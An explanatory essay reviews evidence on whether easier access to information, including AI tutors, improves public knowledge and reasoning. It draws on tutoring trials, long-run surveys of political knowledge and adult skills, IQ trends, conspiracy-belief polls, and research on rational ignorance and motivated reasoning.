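# Can AI Help Educate the General Public? Why Access to Information Has Not by Itself Changed How People Reason

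## What access, knowledge and reasoning mean, and how each is measured

People have hoped for more than two centuries that easier access to information would make the public reason better. Printing, broadcasting and the internet each raised this hope, as have AI systems that can explain a subject and answer questions about it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave a bold version of it in *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, usually known as the *Sketch*, which was published posthumously in 1795.

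Condorcet thought that in print "all the advantage is on the side of truth". In his account, the press makes many copies cheaply, so anyone who can read can get books that suit them, and the ease of reading makes more people want to learn. Facts travel further and faster. Readers who have never met come to share a public opinion, and critics attack new errors before they become established. Censors cannot win, he argued, because one free place with a press is enough to keep a truth in circulation.

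The point about censors is a good one, but it concerns whether ideas escape suppression. A writer for Discover magazine objected that this is very different from enlightenment reaching every person. Condorcet partly saw the problem himself. In the same chapter, he calls the first age of print an epoch of religious massacres and describes people whose schooling had filled them with error so early that their understanding needed "a thorough repair" before instruction could do them much good.

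### From a source existing to a person reasoning better

The claim that an antibiotic will cure the flu, for example, is false because antibiotics act on bacteria and flu is caused by a virus. Correct information about this is free and easy to find in any rich country, but several other conditions must be met before it helps anyone.

Access means being able to obtain information with little money or effort, whether or not one uses it. Someone who has no internet connection or cannot read the language of the page lacks access. Take-up means how many people use the available information and how much they use it. Low take-up is much harder to notice than lack of access, because someone with a fever and half a packet of pills in the cupboard may never look for the information. Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025) report in *Antibiotic Resistance* that 41% of adults in France told the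 national public health agency in 2024 that they had never heard of antibiotic resistance, the process by which bacteria come to survive antibiotics.

Understanding comes next. More than a quarter of the adults in the same survey thought that antibiotic resistance means the human body becomes resistant. They had encountered the idea but misunderstood it, so another leaflet using the same phrase might not help them. Retention is harder to measure. Two in five did not know that antibiotics are useless against flu, but we cannot tell from a survey taken at one time which of them never learned this and which forgot it.

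Belief change is another separate step. A patient can recite the official advice and still privately think the pills she took last winter worked, because she got better, though she would very likely have got better anyway. Even if she comes to see why her recovery proved nothing about the pills, she may not notice the same flaw in her neighbour's argument for a herbal tea. Noticing it would require transfer, which means using a skill learned on one kind of problem on a different kind.

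People's behaviour is a poor guide to whether access, knowledge or reasoning failed. In a 2022 survey for the European Commission, only half of Europeans knew that antibiotics do not work on viruses, and some had taken them for a cold (11%) or flu (10%). But only around 8% of the antibiotics came without a prescription, so doctors may have done much of the faulty reasoning.

Health researchers already work with a similar chain. *Evaluating student's ability to assess treatment claims* (Hinneburg, Gasteiger-Klicpera and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition of health literacy that includes motivation as well as the ability to "access, understand, appraise, and apply" information. Condorcet more or less assumed that people had the motivation. Economists and psychologists have since offered reasons why people may not bother to look for information, or may not want to believe what they find.

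### Measuring facts, beliefs and reasoning

Knowing more facts, holding more accurate beliefs and reasoning better are different outcomes, and a study that measures one gives little evidence about the others.

The cheapest way to measure knowledge is a quiz of facts. A typical item is "True or false: antibiotics are effective against colds and flu." Such a quiz measures what a person can recall or guess, and guessing on true-or-false items gives an average score of 50%.

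Belief scales measure how strongly a person holds a view. For example, researchers might ask how likely it is that an antibiotic would shorten a bout of flu, from 0 (certainly would not) to 100 (certainly would). They usually ask before and after some experience and measure the change. The patient who can recite the advice but trusts her pills would pass the quiz, but her rating on this scale would show that she still expects them to work. If her rating changed, the scale could not show why. She may have weighed the evidence or just deferred to whoever was talking.

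School and college tests measure how well students have learned what they were taught. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave students both multiple-choice questions and essays. For one essay, students had to analyse the three main barriers to scaling up carbon capture, judge which matters most, and support their answer with specific examples. This takes some reasoning, but about a subject the students had just studied.

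A reasoning test uses problems that are new to the person, so they cannot answer from memory. *The Norwegian public's ability to assess treatment claims* (Dahlgren, Furuseth-Olsen and colleagues, 2021) includes an example. Judith wants smoother skin. The younger girls at her school have smoother skin than the older ones, and Judith thinks this is because the younger girls use a cream. Is she correct? The right answer, which requires no knowledge of skin cream, is that one cannot say, because the younger and older girls might differ in other ways. The wrong options include "yes", that it depends on how many girls there are, and that Judith should try the cream and see.

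In most cases, Dahlgren and colleagues counted a respondent as understanding an idea only if they got two such questions right. Someone guessing among four options each time would do that about 6% of the time. They estimate that 64% of Norwegian adults understand the idea behind Judith's mistake, that an outcome can be associated with a treatment without being caused by it. For 13 of the 30 ideas they tested, the share was under half. Only 771 of the 4,500 people invited took part, and they were better educated than average, so even after statistical adjustment the figures may overstate how many adults understand these ideas.

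In an earlier Norwegian survey, which used different questions, only 30% understood the same idea about cause. The later figure was about twice as high, more likely because the questions were easier than because Norwegians had become that much better at reasoning. Scores on reasoning tests can be compared over time or between countries only if the questions are the same or researchers have matched their difficulty. Asking people to rate themselves doesn't solve this problem either. In the same study, 75% of adults said they were likely to question the basis of a treatment claim, but 16% found it easy to judge whether a study's results were trustworthy.

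### Telling cause from coincidence

Researchers on this subject always risk making Judith's mistake too. People who read newspapers know more about politics than people who do not, but that may be because they were more curious to begin with.

The cleanest remedy is a randomised trial, which assigns people, classes or schools by chance to receive something or not. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to a room where AI was allowed or one where it was forbidden, and gave them up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in ability, diligence and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the AI. Everyone then took an unaided test, without AI or any other help, and another a week later. On the immediate test, students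 forbidden to use AI averaged 56.3%, and those allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. After a week, the gap was 3.9 points.

The unaided test is essential because, although graders also gave higher marks to the essays written with AI, those marks could reflect either the student's learning or text the AI wrote.

Researchers can't randomly assign printing presses to sixteenth-century cities, so they look for a natural experiment, in which an accident of history or geography decides who gets access, roughly as a lottery would. Suppose a mountain blocks a television signal from one valley but not from the next. If the valleys were otherwise similar, researchers can learn something about television's effects by comparing them, but that assumption of similarity is always the weak point of the method.

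Difference-in-differences relaxes that requirement. Suppose a town gets broadband and its average test score rises from 50 to 56, while a town without broadband goes from 48 to 52 over the same years. The first town gained 6 points, but 4 of those probably reflect whatever was raising scores in both towns, so the estimated effect of broadband is 2 points. The towns can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without broadband the first town's score would have risen as much as the second's. Nobody can observe that, so researchers mostly defend the assumption by showing that scores in the two towns moved together before broadband arrived.

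To compare results across tests, researchers express them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are in a group. The 7.2-point effect in the AI trial equals 0.28 SD, which implies an SD of about 26 points. An effect of 0.25 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's reviewer of education research, uses the same conversion and calls the result an improvement index. However, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, point out that small programmes often serve similar pupils, whose scores vary less, so the same gain in points equals more SDs.

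Last, the effect of *offering* people something differs from the effect of *using* it. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes a very large American trial that randomly assigned pupils to tutoring at school. Of the pupils assigned to the intensive version, 86% attended at least once, compared with under 3% of the comparison group. Being assigned to tutoring raised scores by 0.046 SD. Pupils who never attended presumably gained nothing, so the whole effect must come from those who did. Dividing 0.046 by the gap in attendance (about 0.83) gives an effect of 0.055 SD for taking part.

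The distinction hardly matters when attendance is that high, but it can matter a great deal for a free app. If an AI tutor lifts its users by 0.30 SD and one person in ten uses it, the average gain across the public is 0.03 SD. Kraft and colleagues prefer the effect of the offer because it is closer to what a policymaker will get. Someone deciding whether to use the app should care more about the effect on users.

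### Why human tutoring is the benchmark

A tutor can notice when a student mistakenly thinks that his own body has become resistant to antibiotics, but a web page cannot. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) summarises the usual explanation of why tutoring works: tutors watch the learning as it happens, spot misunderstandings and give immediate feedback. AI systems can at least attempt all of this, so researchers compare them with human tutors rather than with books. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 2,383 participants in *StudentBench*, motivated by a problem that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom posed in 1984.

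Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", which would take an average pupil from the 50th to the 98th percentile. No school system could give every child a tutor, so the problem was to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well. Promoters of educational software have quoted the figure ever since.

Bloom's two-sigma claim about tutoring does not hold up as a general claim. In Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024), Paul von Hippel traced it to the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. He found that their experiments were well designed and the two-sigma difference was real. But the experiments lasted three weeks, covered topics chosen because the children knew nothing about them (probability and cartography), and ended in tests of exactly that material. Tutored pupils who did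 badly on a quiz also got corrections and a fresh quiz, which pupils in ordinary classes did not. A third group had ordinary class teaching plus the corrections and retests, and gained about 1.1 SD, so roughly half of the two-sigma effect did not come from one-to-one teaching. The narrow tests also increased the measured effect. A 1982 review that von Hippel cites found that tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 SD on tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on broad standardised tests.

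Later reviews found effects close to that lower figure. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024), in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, pooled 89 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an effect of 0.288 SD, enough to take an average pupil to about the 61st percentile. This is a large effect by the standards of education research. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, their earlier working paper, reported 0.37 SD, and both figures are still cited.

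Converting effect sizes into months of schooling mostly adds confusion. Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring* equates 0.29 SD with about four extra months for a typical elementary pupil, while Kraft and colleagues equate 0.3 to 0.4 SD with a school year of reading progress in the upper elementary grades. Percentiles are safer because children learn at different speeds at different ages.

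The effect of tutoring also shrinks as programmes grow. Kraft and colleagues found an overall effect of 0.42 SD across 265 trials. In their preferred samples, drawn from larger American programmes, the effect was 0.21 SD for programmes serving 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those serving 1,000 or more. Bhatt and colleagues measured a still smaller effect, 0.055 SD, which they attribute to pupils receiving less tutoring. Participants got about 17 hours in the year, against an estimated 34 to 82 hours in earlier, more successful trials, and the gain per minute looked about the same. Schools had too many other demands on the day to fit in more tutoring. An AI tutor would ease the shortage of tutors, but it would not by itself free up time in the school day.

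So a fair target for AI is something like 0.3 SD under good conditions, and perhaps half that or less across a whole school system. This benchmark applies only to school learning, because the trials behind it tested children in reading and mathematics. They provide almost no evidence on whether a tutor, human or otherwise, can change what an adult believes about antibiotics or help her recognize a misleading claim about the herbal tea.

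## Surveys over time: what the public knows and how well it reasons

If easier access to information reliably made people better informed, surveys that repeat the same questions decades apart should show the improvement. The longest run of such questions is about American politics, because the polling company Gallup was already quizzing national samples in the 1940s, when few homes had a television.

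### What Americans know about politics

In *Stability and Change in the U.S. Public's Knowledge of Politics*, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1991) surveyed 610 adults by telephone in 1989, using 14 questions that Gallup had asked between 1945 and 1957. The share answering correctly had risen by 4 to 15 percentage points on eight questions, changed by one point on three, and fallen by 5, 9 and 10 points on the other three. Their 1996 book, *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters*, reports that 43% of Americans could name neither of their US senators in 1945, compared with 45% in 1989.

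So Americans knew a little more by 1989. One would have expected a larger gain, because they had also spent far longer in school, and people with more schooling score higher on these quizzes. When Delli Carpini and Keeter compared people with the same level of education, knowledge appeared to have declined on most of the questions.

*An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005) draws on more than 2,000 quiz questions from about 50 years of polling. Only four in ten of the questions could be answered by more than half of respondents. The paper also cites a 1992 survey in which 86% of likely voters knew that President Bush's dog was called Millie, but only 15% knew that both main candidates favoured the death penalty.

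People did learn some things, though. In 1956 and 1960, about 20% of Americans thought the Democrats were the more liberal party on federal aid to minorities, and about as many thought the Republicans were. This was reasonable, because the parties hardly differed. They then moved apart, and in 1964 and 1968 between 50% and 60% named the Democrats. Many people seem to pick up a political fact once it becomes clear and prominent, even if they are not looking for it.

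From the late 1980s, 24-hour cable news became a dominant news source and the internet grew rapidly. Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know* (2007) tested whether these changes had affected how much the public knew. Pew interviewed 1,502 adults and compared their answers with those from earlier surveys.

| Share of US adults who could... | 1989 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the vice president | 74% | 69% |
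| Name their state's governor | 74% | 66% |
| Say that the US has a trade deficit | 81% | 68% |
| Say which party controls the House | 68% | 76% |
| Say that the chief justice is considered conservative | 30% | 37% |

Some of these changes reflect what was in the news. Trade tensions with Japan were a big story in the late 1980s, and the Democrats had just won back the House when Pew did its 2007 survey. News coverage can have a very large effect. In 1990, 60% of Americans could identify John Poindexter, a former White House aide on trial over the Iran-Contra affair. In 2007, only 29% could identify Scooter Libby, another former aide on trial, whose case got much less attention.

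Pew also counted how many people got at least four out of five identical questions right in 1989 and 2007. The share fell slightly, from 51% to 47%. It fell from 80% to 74% among college graduates, from 59% to 51% among people with some college, and from 41% to 30% among people with no more than high school. Over the same period, college graduates grew from 17% to 27% of the population. If people at each level of education had done as well in 2007 as in 1989, the overall share would have risen to about 56%.

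The average score of each education group can fall even if nobody knows any less, because the groups' membership changes. Suppose the best-informed people who would once have stopped at high school start going to college. The high-school group's average falls because it loses its top scorers, and the college graduates' average falls too if the newcomers know less than the existing graduates. So the lower average among college graduates doesn't show that they had become more ignorant. College may mostly sort people by how much they would have known anyway, or it may teach them about politics while something else cancelled the gain, and these figures are consistent with both explanations.

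Newer surveys are hard to compare with older ones. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life* found that 73% of adults knew in September 2025 that Republicans controlled the House. A similar share, 76%, knew which party controlled the House in 2007, but the 2025 question was multiple choice. The format can make a large difference. In early 2007, 36% of Americans could name Vladimir Putin as president of Russia without prompting, while 60% picked him from a list. For control of the House, the list added only six points. These results, at least, show no sign of improvement.

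Civic knowledge may have risen. In the 2016 election year, only a quarter of Americans could name all three branches of government, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans’ Knowledge of the Branches of Government Is Declining*. *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that 65% could in August 2026. The figure was 70% in 2025, but that difference could easily be chance. The rise since 2016 is surprisingly large for a fact taught in every school, and changes in survey method may explain part of it. Still, it doesn't fit well with the idea that public knowledge never changes.

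### Reading, arithmetic and problem solving

People can name the vice president without reasoning. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the Survey of Adult Skills, which comes closer to measuring reasoning. For the 2023 round, interviewers tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Do adults have the skills they need to thrive* (2024).

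In the literacy test, people find and use information in texts, including digital texts that combine several sources, and judge whether it is accurate and relevant. The numeracy test includes interpreting figures on interactive websites and in infographics. A third test covers "adaptive problem solving", in which the conditions of a problem may change while people work on it. This is probably the closest of the three to reasoning about something new, but earlier rounds tested a different kind of problem solving, so there are no earlier scores to compare.

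The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares two rounds of literacy and numeracy scores for the 27 countries and economies that have both. The earlier scores are in most cases from 2011 or 2012. Literacy rose significantly in only two countries, Finland (by 15 points on a 500-point scale) and Denmark (by 9). It fell in 11, with the largest drops in Poland (31 points), Lithuania (28), Korea (23) and New Zealand (21), and was stable in the other 14. The Polish figure is doubtful because many respondents there answered in unusual ways. Numeracy rose in eight countries and economies, including Finland and Singapore (17 points each), and fell in seven.

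Populations also became older and, in most countries, included more immigrants, who may be taking the test in a second language. The OECD estimated the effect of these changes by reweighting the 2023 results to match the earlier population's mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds. This reduces the fall in literacy from 11.9 points to 5.6 in Austria, and from 6.7 to 5 in France. Norway and Sweden would have improved instead of staying the same. But in most countries the adjustment makes only a modest difference, so population change does not explain the general pattern.

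Schooling doesn't explain the decline either, since it should have pushed scores up. The share of adults with a degree or other tertiary qualification grew in every country except Israel, New Zealand and Poland. Yet average literacy among tertiary-educated adults fell in 13 countries and rose only in Finland. The OECD warns that expanding higher education changes who is in each group, a problem that also applies to Pew's college graduates.

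The averages also don't show how much adults differ. Germany's average literacy score was stable, but its strongest readers improved while its weakest got worse. The gap between the top and bottom tenths of adults widened in 17 of the 27 places for literacy and in 13 for numeracy. Political knowledge is also unequal among Americans. On a 50-question quiz that Delli Carpini describes, the best-informed 30% of adults got more than seven in ten questions right, and the least-informed 30% got about one in four.

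Among people aged 16 to 24, who grew up with the internet, literacy rose in only three places (England, Finland and Norway) and fell in eight. But numeracy in that age group rose in ten, a better record than for adults as a whole.

An international literacy survey from 1994 to 1998 allows a longer comparison for 17 countries, though it was done on paper and with looser quality controls. Only Finland shows an overall improvement since then. Average scores in the two surveys differed by less than 20 points everywhere except Poland and Sweden. Scores changed little, given how much more text people had access to in 2023 than in 1995.

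### The rise of IQ scores and its reversal

Average scores on intelligence tests, by contrast, rose through most of the twentieth century. This trend is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large reviews that found a gain of about three IQ points per decade. Test makers set the standard deviation of IQ at 15 points, so fifty years of such gains equal one standard deviation. A person with an average score would have been at about the 84th percentile fifty years earlier.

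*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that the gains were about twice as large for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, as for crystallised intelligence, which covers learned knowledge such as vocabulary. This is a serious problem for the view that human reasoning stays the same whatever happens around it. Researchers usually attribute the gains to better nutrition, medical care and schooling, though some also mention exposure to technology. It is unclear how far the gains extend beyond the tests. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cautions that younger generations may outscore older ones without being any smarter in practice.

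Then scores began to fall in some countries. A review cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Norway has particularly good records because its army tests young men before service. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes gains there until the mid-1990s, then a sharp decline in arithmetic and vocabulary.

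In 2018, the Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested whether scores had changed because different families were having children or because immigration had changed who took the test. They compared brothers born in different years. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in the mix of families cannot explain why a later-born brother scores lower. They found both the rise and the decline within families, which means that something in the environment must have caused them.

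It is less clear what that was. The web could hardly have started the decline, since the young men tested in the mid-1990s had grown up without it. Other researchers discussed in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* suggest that people came to rely on digital tools for calculation and that the vocabulary test had become outdated. If a test asks about words that have gone out of use, scores will fall even if young people know as many words as their fathers did. A recent study of Norwegian military data likewise attributes much of the change to the test's properties and to more specialised abilities, so the decline may not reflect a general loss of intelligence.

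### Belief in conspiracy theories

Many people fear that the internet has made beliefs less accurate. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) cites polls in which 59% of Americans said people are more likely to believe conspiracy theories than they were 25 years ago, and about 77% blamed social media and the internet for the increase.

To check whether belief in conspiracy theories had grown, Uscinski and colleagues repeated old poll questions in the same words. They covered 46 theories, with gaps between polls of seven months to 55 years. They would have concluded that belief was growing if most of the theories had gained believers, or if the gains had been larger than the losses. They found no systematic increase in the United States, or in six European countries between 2016 and 2018.

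For example, in August 2019, 5% of Americans said they believed in QAnon, a theory about a secret war between Donald Trump and a ring of child traffickers. In May 2021, 6% did. The share who thought that powerful people had deliberately created and released the coronavirus went from 31% in March 2020 to 29% in May 2021. Between June 2020 and May 2021, belief that the virus was being used to install tracking devices in people's bodies fell from 18% to 12%. Of the beliefs in these pandemic polls, only the belief that the number of deaths had been exaggerated clearly became more common, rising from 29% to 36%.

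The method has some weaknesses. The researchers ran all their later polls on the 37 older theories online with volunteers, while some of the earlier polls used random samples or telephone interviews. They also acknowledge that conspiracy-minded people may have become less willing to answer polls, which would hide an increase in belief. And they could only repeat questions from earlier polls, so a person who has added new theories to his old ones might look unchanged.

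The survey results support neither optimists nor pessimists about the internet. In May 2021, when anyone with a phone could look up the evidence, 34% of Americans agreed that elites in government and Hollywood were running a massive child sex trafficking racket.

Changes in political opinion are even harder to interpret. The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij used American election surveys from 2004 to 2016 to estimate what people would want if they were fully informed, and compared this with what they actually wanted. The gap shrank on immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws. He had predicted this for a "post-truth" era, in which information affects people's preferences less. But the gap would also shrink if the public had become better informed.

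### How much the trends can prove

None of these trends has a comparison group. Americans took up cable news and the web in roughly the same years that newspapers lost readers and more people went to college. If the web added five points to the average quiz score and the decline of newspapers took five away, the average would not move, and a survey could not distinguish this from the web having no effect. Flat scores therefore show only that any benefit from access was too small to outweigh the other changes, not that access is useless.

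There is also very little long-run evidence on how well people judge whether a claim is supported, which is the reasoning that matters most here. The Norwegian surveys on treatment claims used different questions each time, and solving IQ puzzles is very different from deciding whether to trust a headline.

People reason better in some ways than they used to. They became much better at abstract puzzles during the twentieth century, and adults in eight of the 27 countries and economies the OECD compared recently became better with numbers. But although information became vastly more abundant after the late 1980s and average schooling rose, Americans showed no general gain in political knowledge up to 2007, and adult literacy has improved in hardly any of the countries tested.

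## Theories of why cheaper information may leave reasoning unchanged

So much new information may have changed so little because most people had nothing to gain from using it. The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known version of this argument in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). He assumed that voters, like anybody else, weigh what they would gain against what they would give up, and concluded that most of them should not make a special effort to learn about politics.

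### Rational ignorance

Economists call this rational ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because learning it costs more than the knowledge is worth to you.

Suppose Anna would be $2,000 better off if the party with the better tax policy won the next election, but she doesn't know which party that is. She could find out with 20 hours of reading, which is $300 of her time if she values it at $15 an hour. The reading would be well worth it if she chose the government by herself, but millions of other people are voting too. If the chance that her vote decides the election is one in a million, her expected gain from voting correctly is at most $2,000 divided by a million, or a fifth of a cent, which is worth about half a second of her time.

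If the newspapers and books she needs used to cost $50 and the internet makes them free, the cost of becoming informed falls from $350 to $300, but the benefit is still a fifth of a cent. Downs made the same point in 1957, arguing that even free data take time to absorb.

Anna would benefit if most voters were well informed, because governments would then have to adopt policies that served them. But she would get that benefit whether or not she did her 20 hours of reading, and if nobody else studied, her reading would achieve nothing. So each person sensibly leaves the reading to others, and most voters stay poorly informed.

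Downs allowed for exceptions, such as people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or want to persuade other voters or lobby the government. If he was right, free information should mostly help people who were already interested.

The arithmetic depends heavily on Anna caring only about herself. Suppose the better policy is worth $2,000 to each of 100 million people, and she values a dollar for a stranger as much as a cent for herself. The policy is then worth $2 billion to her, and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election is worth $2,000, which easily justifies the reading. If she cared only about herself, the same arithmetic would also imply that she shouldn't vote. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* draws that conclusion for people who feel that their vote won't be decisive, but well over a hundred million Americans vote in presidential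 elections. Evidently people don't decide by Downs's calculation alone, though weak incentives may still have roughly the effect he described.

Rational ignorance is also a less convincing explanation outside politics. A patient benefits personally from learning that antibiotics don't work on flu, and learning it takes a minute. Yet two in five French adults didn't know it. Perhaps they leave such things to their doctors, but doctors sometimes get them wrong.

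### Attention and the price of a false belief

For Downs, an extra source of free information is at worst useless, because a busy person can ignore it. Herbert Simon was more concerned. In a 1971 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In the rest of the sentence, which Jonaityte and Warglien also quote in *Attention and Organizations*, he added that people then need to divide their attention efficiently among too many sources.

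Someone with a free hour in the evening still has only one hour after a thousand new sources appear. One of them may be an excellent encyclopaedia, but he has to find it and choose it over the other 999. He may even end up knowing less. Downs assumed that everyone picks up some political news without trying, from small talk, a newspaper at the barber's or the car radio. Someone with a phone can fill those minutes with whatever he likes best, which for most people probably isn't the news.

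Cheap publishing also helps persuaders. Downs pointed out that persuaders supply only the facts that favour their own side, so a voter could be badly misled without encountering a false statement.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters make the same errors as each other because some false beliefs are pleasant to hold. Ignorance alone doesn't explain why people are so often confident and wrong. People who knew they were ignorant would say "don't know", and if they guessed, their errors would largely cancel out. A man may enjoy believing that foreigners are to blame for his town's lost jobs. If this leads him to vote for a tariff that would cost him $2,000, and his vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, his expected loss is a fifth of a cent. If he ran an import business and made a similar mistake about his suppliers, he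 would lose much more and would probably think harder.

Caplan's argument is gloomier than Downs's. Anna might read more if reading took less time, but the man with the pleasant belief already has enough time and information, and he would change his mind only if he wanted to give the belief up.

### The skin-cream experiment

An accurate belief can also harm the person who holds it. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out that an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but if his friends think it is the wrong opinion, he could lose their trust or even work. This would give him a reason to engage in motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. Kahan and colleagues think this happens only on the rare questions where a person's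 answer has become a sign of which group he belongs to. Americans do not split by party, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

In 2013, they gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. Some participants saw a study of whether banning concealed handguns affects crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* explains the task with these figures:

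| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 out of 298) and in 84% of the cities without it (107 out of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. It is easy to conclude instead that gun control increased crime, because 223 is much larger than 107.

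Other participants saw the same kind of table, about whether patients' rashes got better or worse with or without a new skin cream. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so the right answer to the gun question suited liberals in one version and conservatives in the other.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer from two options, which is worse than random guessing. Skill with numbers helped on the skin-cream question: 75% of the tenth of participants who were best with numbers got it right, but only 57% of that group got the gun question right.

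People whose politics matched the right answer were more likely to find it than people whose politics matched the wrong one. Surprisingly, this gap was larger among people with strong number skills (45 percentage points) than among people with weak number skills (25 points). Kahan and colleagues argue that a skilled person who likes the tempting wrong answer stops there, just as an unskilled person does, but a skilled person who dislikes it keeps looking and is able to find the mistake.

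If this is right, better education could make political disagreement worse by giving each side more skilful advocates. But the estimate was imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. Roughly 110 people scored as high as those in the strong group, spread over four versions of the problem.

Other researchers mostly failed to reproduce this result. The original team objected that many of these studies used small samples that did not represent the public, and a guest post in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), on Kahan's project site, disputed one early failed replication. To address the objection about samples, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 Americans from a representative panel that one of the original researchers had accepted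 as suitable. They asked participants about gun control and four other divisive topics.

Participants did show political bias, as they were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their side. But number skills helped by the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not. On gun control, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

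Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by other teams. One reproduced the original finding, six did not, and three had mixed results. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, one of the six, likewise found political bias that did not depend on numerical skill. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found motivated reasoning, but was inconclusive about the role of numeracy. So people seem to misread evidence in favour of their own side, by a moderate amount, and there is little reason to fear that improving their reasoning would make this worse.

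### Bias or lack of effort

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued that people fall for political falsehoods mostly because they don't think hard enough. In a 2019 study, they found that people who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were also better at telling false news headlines from true ones, even when the false headlines favoured their own party. If people mainly used their intelligence to defend their side, the good puzzle-solvers should have been more likely to believe those headlines. The study can't show that thinking harder caused the better judgments, since good puzzle-solvers may also know more about the news.

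Bias and lack of effort can produce the same mistake. Someone unwilling to calculate percentages may answer with what he already believes. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested whether making the problem easier would help. They gave British participants tables of the same kind, about either skin cream or whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for extremism. Everyone tried the problem twice and got help the second time.

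In their first experiment, the help was a written explanation of the calculation, including the resulting percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias shrank only slightly. The researchers suspect that many people didn't read the explanation properly.

The second experiment added percentages to the table next to the raw numbers. Before this, 64% of the most authoritarian participants answered the prayer-room question correctly when the right answer was that extremism had increased, but only 31% did when the right answer was that it had decreased. Afterward, the figures were 64% and 62%. Among the least authoritarian participants, a gap of 19 points in the opposite direction fell to 13. These groups were small, and nobody tried the problem a second time without the percentages, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Still, many participants accepted an unwelcome answer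 once it was easy to see.

Lack of effort can't be the whole explanation, though. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people what they already believed about each topic, and after accounting for those beliefs, they still found an advantage of about 8 points for answers that suited people's politics.

Gustafsson and colleagues' results give mixed support to the hope that AI will improve reasoning. An assistant that does the arithmetic could prevent many biased mistakes. But people apparently skipped the explanation that might have taught them to do the arithmetic themselves, and the percentages they did use would not help them with the next table.

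### The illusion of understanding

Anna knows she is ignorant and decides to stay that way, but many people never make that choice because they think they already understand.

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with objects such as zippers and can openers. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood 48 items. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. In a later calculation from two of the studies, the effect was about half a standard deviation.

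The effect, known as the illusion of explanatory depth, was smaller for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, and for procedures such as cooking pasta. This makes sense, because someone who has forgotten a capital notices at once, while a vague idea of how a zipper works feels like knowledge until one tries to apply it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. For example, someone who can pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may feel that he understands Bluetooth.

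Gaviria and Corredor review research that found that even graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field. They also cite evidence that people overrate their knowledge of a topic more when they think others in their community understand it.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access gets easier. A person who feels she already knows something has no reason to look it up.

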